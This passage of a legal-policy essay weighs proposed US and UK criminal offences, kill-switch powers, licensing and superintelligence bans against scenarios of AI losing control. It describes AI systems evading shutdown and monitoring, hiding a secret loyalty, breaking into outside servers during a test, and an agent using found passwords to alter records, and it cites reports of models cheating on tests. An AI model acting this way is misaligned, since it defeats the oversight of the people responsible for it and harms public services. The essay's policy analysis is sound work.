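- *A serious danger.* The act created a substantial risk that the system would disable one of these functions, or take it out of the responsible officials' control, and that they could not restore it within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
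- *A guilty mind.* The defendant knew about the risk or consciously ignored it.
- *No lawful authority.* Nobody with legal power over the function had knowingly agreed to the risk.

Many American states already punish people who recklessly put someone else in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. This offence would apply the same idea to public services, without requiring force, an accomplice or a completed takeover. The company head knew what the hidden loyalty would let him do, so he would be guilty as soon as he trained it into a model meant for ministries and the armed forces, though prosecutors would still have to discover it.

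A law that banned "endangering government control" would probably be too vague. In Kolender v. Lawson (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because it left officers to decide what that meant. A list of public functions would avoid much of this problem, but "substantial risk" is harder to define when experts disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Court struck down a sentencing law that made judges estimate the risk posed by an imagined typical version of a crime. It added that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply such a standard to what a defendant actually did, as the proposed offence would.

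Congress could give developers clearer notice by naming warning signs. The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, lists systems that interfere with shutdown instructions, evade monitoring, alter safety restrictions or gain unauthorised access, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill on reporting and audits, would treat loss of control of a model as a reportable incident even if it caused no harm, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. But a warning sign alone should not be enough for a conviction. Slabe notes that METR found frontier models routinely trying to cheat in tests, so treating every bad test result as a crime could make almost any release illegal.

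Governments might also use the offence against their opponents. An editor whose articles brought down a minister would be safe under this definition, and so would striking programmers at a tax agency, because neither publishing nor striking is a listed act. A developer that stopped supplying the armed forces would be in more danger, because cutting off a model could disable a listed function. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance, and an angry administration might have called that refusal a threat to national defence. The statute should therefore exempt companies that decline or end a contract, perhaps after a notice period. It should also exempt systems that refuse unlawful orders. Otherwise, THE OFFICIAL could prosecute the developer of the one system that would not remove voters from the roll.

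Even a well-drafted exemption depends on an honest prosecutor and an independent judge. The official could charge a rival's supplier on weak evidence and ruin it before trial, while his own suppliers faced no investigation. State prosecutors could bring cases over state services without his permission, but they could not stop him from bringing false charges.

### The two cases

The developer in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM would probably be guilty of Slabe's offence if lost public services counted towards the threshold. After two written warnings, it could hardly prove that releasing the model to meet a launch date was a reasonable precaution. The managers who ignored the warnings would not be guilty of it, because the offence covers only companies.

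The developer might be liable under the Hawley–Murphy bill, because the system entered outside servers and disabled government computers, which is the kind of damage the bill addresses. But the warnings were about evading shutdown, so prosecutors would also need evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, that the system could hack. The developer's own test results would probably provide that evidence.

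The developer would be guilty of Krook's offence with or without the warnings. If it had run every test its competitors ran and found nothing, it would probably have a defence under Slabe's proposal but not under Krook's. Florida's plan might not apply, because it covers AI products that participate in a crime, and there may have been no crime in this case. The managers would be guilty of the endangerment offence only if they had realised that a model that evades shutdown might disable a listed service, and a jury could reasonably doubt that they had.

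In THE TRESPASSING AGENT, altering several hundred permit records would almost certainly fall below Slabe's threshold. It is also far from the society-wide harm in Krook's offence for developers, and permits are not on the list of protected functions. The Hawley–Murphy bill comes closest to covering the case, since the agent's developer could be guilty if the developer knew that the agent tried any password it found and did nothing to stop it. The builder knowingly ran the agent, but he was not reckless, because he did not know that it might break in.

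He would be less safe under Krook's rule for users. If it were common knowledge by then that agents misuse old passwords, he could be guilty even if he didn't know it. That seems harsh for a man who only asked about his permits. He also could not use a contract to shift the blame. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can decide which company pays for the damage, but they cannot transfer criminal guilt from either side to the other.

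### Objections

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative commentary, compares the Hawley–Murphy bill to making a carmaker pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars. The comparison fits Florida's plan fairly well, since the gunman chose to shoot, but it does not fit the attack on Hugging Face, where the developer's own agents broke in during its own test and no outside criminal was involved.

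A fairer version of the objection is that a developer may be blameless because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliable. Slabe's defence answers this if "reasonable" means what a careful company could have done at the time, but somebody would still have to decide what that was. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. A jury might have to decide whether this kind of supervision was careful enough.

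Krook discusses an English negligence rule that could help developers know what to do. Under this rule, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided the practice stands up to logical scrutiny. But a handful of companies would largely be setting the standard for themselves, so judges would have to be willing to reject it.

Several Republican senators worry that the United States will fall behind China, and RedState argues that heavy liability would slow American companies down. A developer could not escape the law just by moving its laboratory abroad, because Congress can punish harm that occurs in the United States. But American prosecutors could do little about a Chinese company with no staff or assets within their reach, so the law would mostly burden that company's competitors. How serious this is depends on how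 much good safeguards would delay them. A few weeks of extra testing would be easy to defend, but a year's delay would give a rival a large advantage. A company that already took reasonable care would have little to change under Slabe's proposal, but would still risk prosecution under Krook's offence.

Creating new crimes might also discourage companies from looking for accidents. Anthropic did not know about its three break-ins until it searched its own records after the Hugging Face attack. If knowing about one break-in could help convict a company after another, its lawyers might advise against searching. Painter asked the senators for more public reporting, and Hawley wanted liability. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

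A statute could serve both aims. It could require a company to prove that it regularly searched for escapes, among other precautions, so that failing to search would make conviction more likely. It could also bar prosecutors from using a company's prompt report of a minor escape against it. The Justice Department already declines to prosecute some companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage. The protection for reports should end if the company learns of a danger and does nothing, as the managers did in THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM.

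## Proposed licences, shutdown powers and bans

A new criminal offence is useful only if someone can still investigate it and hold a trial. Several legislators therefore want the law to stop dangerous AI systems before they do serious harm. Their bills, none of which has become law, would ban the most capable systems, make developers submit to licensed inspectors, or let officials shut systems down.

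### The argument for acting early

The argument has four steps:

1. Prosecutors, judges and regulators can punish people only while the state still functions.
2. An AI system, or a person commanding one, might stop it functioning.
3. Nobody could then punish those responsible, and a plotter who expects to succeed has little reason to fear punishment beforehand.
4. The law should therefore control the most capable systems before anyone loses control of them.

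The argument is strongest for a complete takeover. In THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM, several states lose important services, but federal prosecutors and courts can still act. The possibility of a complete takeover is a forecast. Even if it is right, early rules are worthwhile only if the reduction in danger outweighs their drawbacks.

Opponents reply that such rules would restrict a great deal of harmless work because of a takeover that may never happen. Suppose that delaying new models costs society $100 billion and that a takeover would cost $50 trillion. Removing a 1% chance of a takeover would then save $500 billion on average, five times the cost of the delay, but removing a chance of one in 10,000 would save only $5 billion, a twentieth of the cost. Nobody can yet show which probability is closer to the truth.

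Supporters can answer that a legislature can repeal a bad rule, but cannot regain control of an AI system by passing a law. That is a good reason to accept some unnecessary regulation, but not an unlimited amount, because repealing a rule does not undo all the harm it has caused. For example, patients could die while a rule delayed a new medicine.

Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* reports that, in a discussion among British peers, Baroness Harding cited the Warnock committee as a precedent for regulating early. In the 1980s, the committee proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament made this law in 1990, and researchers did not come close to the limit until 2016. The rule worked partly because days are easy to count. Legislators have no equally simple measure of when an AI system could overpower a government.

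One compromise is to make the government's powers depend on evidence about a particular system. The bills differ greatly in how much evidence they require and how long officials would have to wait for it.

### What the American bills would do

The rows on the first two bills follow their texts, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The row on Anthropic's draft follows The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The last row combines the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

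| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Role of a judge | Power | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, or 10 deaths | Secretary of Homeland Security | Can review an order afterwards | Restrict or shut down a model | $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Secretary of Commerce | Can review a final order; before that, can hear only some constitutional claims | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | $10 million a day; 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
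| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Federal government | Must approve first | Block a model's release or use | Not reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A system's capabilities | A new federal department | None reported for the department's orders | Refuse permission to develop or release a model; disable or destroy a system | 20 years in prison; a company could lose its right to operate |

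Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that each took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model and cut off its users, and they would have to report incidents within 15 days. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law now guarantees that developers can shut their systems down (*AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

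The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would create licences for inspectors rather than for AI models. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to their staff, records and systems. The organization would report at least every six months on whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks adequately. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order. Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far, because inspectors could update their methods without waiting for Congress to change the law.

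The inspectors would have a hard job. The bill treats a model as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so they might have to weigh possible cures for diseases against a small chance of mass death. Anthropic (2026) calls frontier AI evaluation a "young" discipline in the policy framework it published before its draft bill. Developers would also choose and pay their own inspectors. The bill addresses this conflict of interest with rules on independence and funding, and an inspector could lose its licence for approving an unsafe model.

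Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The bill would require testing, public reporting, independent evaluation and a security programme. According to The Straits Times, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban in September. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator writes safety rules. It and the two House bills were still in committee when last reported, and each will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

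### Whether the triggers fit

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same thresholds as California's disclosure law, so a bloodless coup is just as hard to bring under them. A Secretary of Commerce who discovered THE COMPANY HEAD's secret loyalty would have to show that it threatened more than 50 people or $1 billion of property, because a threat to the government's authority would not be enough on its own. The Secretary might be able to show this, since the model could ground military aircraft and disrupt emergency communications.

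The Kill Switch Act fits this case better. Its list of incidents includes a system concealing an intention or capability from a monitoring mechanism, which could describe a secret loyalty. The list also includes $100 million in "economic damages", a category broad enough to include the cost of halting government payments. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue the order before the takeover, because the plotter runs the company that would receive it and would by then have cut off the department's communications.

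THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM shows a gap in the Kill Switch Act. Both of the developer's warnings came from tests, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so the Secretary could do nothing until after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the inspectors could read the warnings and the Secretary could stop the release, provided the evidence showed an imminent danger on the required scale.

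The same exclusion makes it unclear whether the Kill Switch Act would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking part in a structured test throughout. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. Congress could settle this by making the exclusion end as soon as a system reaches an outside computer.

In other ways the bill may cover too much. It defines loss of control to include a system pursuing "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The agent in THE TRESPASSING AGENT arguably did that when it altered permits after the builder had asked only for an explanation. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so suspending the builder's account might be lawful when shutting down the whole model would not be. But a popular model could cause minor incidents of this kind every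 day, and its developer would have to report each one.

Using a shutdown power also requires a replacement for the system. In THE DEPENDENT AGENCY, an order to switch off the vendor's model would stop every benefit payment. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consider requiring developers to be able to move such work to a backup or an earlier version. That would help only if the agency still had staff who could run the replacement.

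### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders–Casar bill would ban any system that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition does not specify which humans, which matters to developers because they could face 20 years in prison. If the standard is an average adult, some current models might already meet it. If it is the best expert in each field, the ban might not apply to any system until much later.

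The other definition comes closer than any other American proposal to banning a system because it could overpower the state. It covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", even if they have caused no harm. Inspectors could not safely test for this ability directly. The new department would have to infer it from narrower tests of skills such as hacking, deception and avoiding shutdown, and experts could disagree about how to combine the results.

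A ban based on capability could also miss dangers that come from where a system is used. THE COMPANY HEAD's model may be no more capable than competing models, but it can lock officials out because the ministries and armed forces have given it access to their systems. In a laboratory, without that access, the same model might not seem able to overthrow a government.

The dispute is therefore partly about what to measure. A rule on capability can apply during training, before anyone depends on the system. A rule on deployment, such as a limit on how many essential services may use one company's model, would do more about THE COMPANY HEAD and would not require defining superintelligence.

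In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* provides for a ban on developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems and for powers to monitor and control them, but does not mention power over the state. Sobel had earlier argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that pursuing superintelligence should be illegal.

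A separate amendment he proposed to a cybersecurity bill is more specific. It defines superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On an ordinary reading, a system must be able to do all three. THE COMPANY HEAD's model might not qualify, because it obeys him throughout and so never escapes human oversight. THE RUNAWAY SYSTEM escapes oversight, but disabling public services in one country might not upend international stability.

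The amendment would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an emergency. The American kill switch depends on the developer being able to control its own model, so it would not stop copies that have moved to somebody else's servers. The owner of those servers could still shut them down. However, this could also cut off a hospital's records or a newspaper's website hosted in the same data centre, and copies outside Britain would keep running.

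### When the regulator is the danger

Anyone who can shut down AI systems also has power over everyone who depends on them. An official who controlled licences could approve the developers whose systems obeyed his unlawful orders and delay the others. With a kill switch, he could shut down a model that refused to freeze his opponents' accounts.

The bills would also give him more targeted powers. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security decided that an incident had occurred, the Kill Switch Act would allow an order to suspend particular users whom the Secretary had identified as likely to break the law or a product's terms of service. These users could include an opposition party's campaign staff. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to judge whether it was, and the broad definition of loss of control would make it easy to find an incident.

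Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order can apply to "particular persons or categories of persons". This would let the Commerce Department block a dangerous customer without cutting off everyone else. But an order could also suspend a powerful model for the public while leaving it available to federal agencies. That would give the government the exclusive access that Forethought identifies as one route to a coup. Congress could prevent this by requiring any order that covers the general public to cover the executive branch too, with narrow exceptions for investigating or repairing the model.

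A ban could have the same effect if it did not bind the government. The Sanders–Casar summary prohibits any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence. In Return Mail v. United States Postal Service (2019), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. "Entity" may be broader, but a bill meant to prevent a takeover should expressly name federal agencies and the armed forces.

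Of the drafters' proposed safeguards, Anthropic's is the strongest in principle, because a judge would have to approve an order before it took effect. The drawback is delay, although judges can approve urgent search warrants within hours. Congress could also borrow from foreign-intelligence law, which lets the attorney general begin emergency surveillance without a court order if the government applies for one within seven days. A similar rule would let officials stop a runaway system immediately but require a court to review their decision soon afterwards.

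The FRONTIER Act relies more on deadlines and publicity. Commerce could issue a provisional order before completing its findings, but it would expire within 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, though the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need new findings to renew it. Congress would receive every order within three days, and Commerce would have to publish the final ones. These rules would make prolonged abuse hard to hide, but 45 days could be enough to shut down a service during an election campaign.

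The bill is also meant to stop the president from getting around these limits. No federal official, "including the President", could use any other means to restrict a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any such restriction. If the president ignored the statute, courts would probably be sceptical of any claim that he had independent power to act, as they were when Truman seized the steel mills.

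However, the president could give a different reason. When Commerce barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June, it cited the danger that foreign military intelligence might use them. A future administration could do the same and argue that the FRONTIER Act did not apply. That argument might succeed unless the developer could prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

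An American shutdown order could disable AI models that foreign governments rely on. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology. The Kill Switch Act would require a developer to notify affected users as soon as practicable, but would not give foreign governments time to find a replacement.

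### Computer code as speech

Under the First Amendment, US courts are especially reluctant to allow prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Developers could therefore challenge a requirement to get a licence before publishing or running an AI model if courts treated the model as speech.

Their best-known precedent is Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999). In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but federal export rules required a licence. A Ninth Circuit panel held that the rules were an unlawful prior restraint, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules and the larger panel never ruled, so the decision is not binding.

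Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for his students. In Junger v. Daley (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it recognised that code performs functions as well as expressing ideas, and that the government may have more freedom to regulate those functions.

That distinction helps the government defend restrictions on AI. A frontier model consists mostly of billions of numbers that no human can read as an explanation of anything. An order to stop a model from attacking computers targets what the model does, so a court would probably uphold the order if it restricted no more speech than necessary. The government would have a harder case if it stopped a researcher from publishing a paper on how to train a model, or suspended a chatbot because of its political answers.

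If a court treated a model's release as protected speech, the timing of judicial review could decide the case. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a cinema owner who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. It held that a censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. Anthropic's requirement of prior approval by a judge comes closest to meeting that standard.

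The FRONTIER Act could be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge because it bars courts from reviewing a provisional order, except to hear a claim that the emergency powers or the Secretary's authority are themselves unconstitutional. A developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but thought a particular order had censored it might have to wait weeks for a judge to hear its case. Congress could fix this by letting courts hear any constitutional objection immediately.

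### Property and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A developer that had spent billions of dollars on a banned model would probably seek compensation. Such a claim would seldom block the law, because the usual remedy is payment, but the possible cost might discourage officials from using their powers.

Courts often deny compensation when the government destroys property to prevent harm. Virginia ordered owners to cut down red cedar trees because a disease they carried was killing nearby apple orchards, and in Miller v. Schoene (1928) the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to pay for the trees. An order to delete a model that was attacking computers looks similar. It would be harder to decide whether the government owed compensation for deleting a model that had caused no harm but belonged to a newly banned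 category.

A temporary pause is easier to defend than permanent destruction. In Tahoe-Sierra v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, and that judges had to consider all the circumstances, including the halt's length and purpose. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill lasts until a regulator is ready, which an administration could delay indefinitely, so the pause would be easier to defend if it had a deadline.

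The government would be much more likely to owe compensation if it took a model for its own use. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the US Supreme Court required compensation when the government demanded part of farmers' raisin crops. But compensation would be a poor safeguard in THE OFFICIAL, because taxpayers would pay for the official to acquire the system.

### Overriding state law

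The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted covers these subjects. The word "new" is ambiguous. The ban might spare laws that states have already passed, or it might apply to any duty that federal law does not impose. States could still apply general laws, such as negligence law, and regulate how people use AI.

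The Constitution probably allows the FRONTIER Act to override state laws. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that told states not to permit sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. But the Court explained that Congress can override state laws when it regulates private people or companies. The FRONTIER Act regulates developers directly, so a state would have difficulty showing that Congress was giving orders to its legislature.

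The stronger objections concern policy. Supporters want one national standard instead of up to 50 state standards. The Institute for Law & AI opposed an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, but said that a similar bill with narrower limits on states and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objects to the limits on states and says that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. Employees could use the bill's confidential channel for the public to report safety incidents, but a violation is not always an incident.

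Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, including California's. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The draft is consistent with that position only if it would be a strong enough law itself, and Bullock's comparison with the FRONTIER Act gives some reason to doubt that.

State authority matters more when the federal government is the source of the danger. The FRONTIER Act preserves some of that authority by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break the disclosure and inspection rules. But only the federal attorney general could enforce an emergency order. If THE OFFICIAL were president, he could tell that attorney general to ignore a dangerous system that served him, and the states would have lost some of their own power to investigate it.
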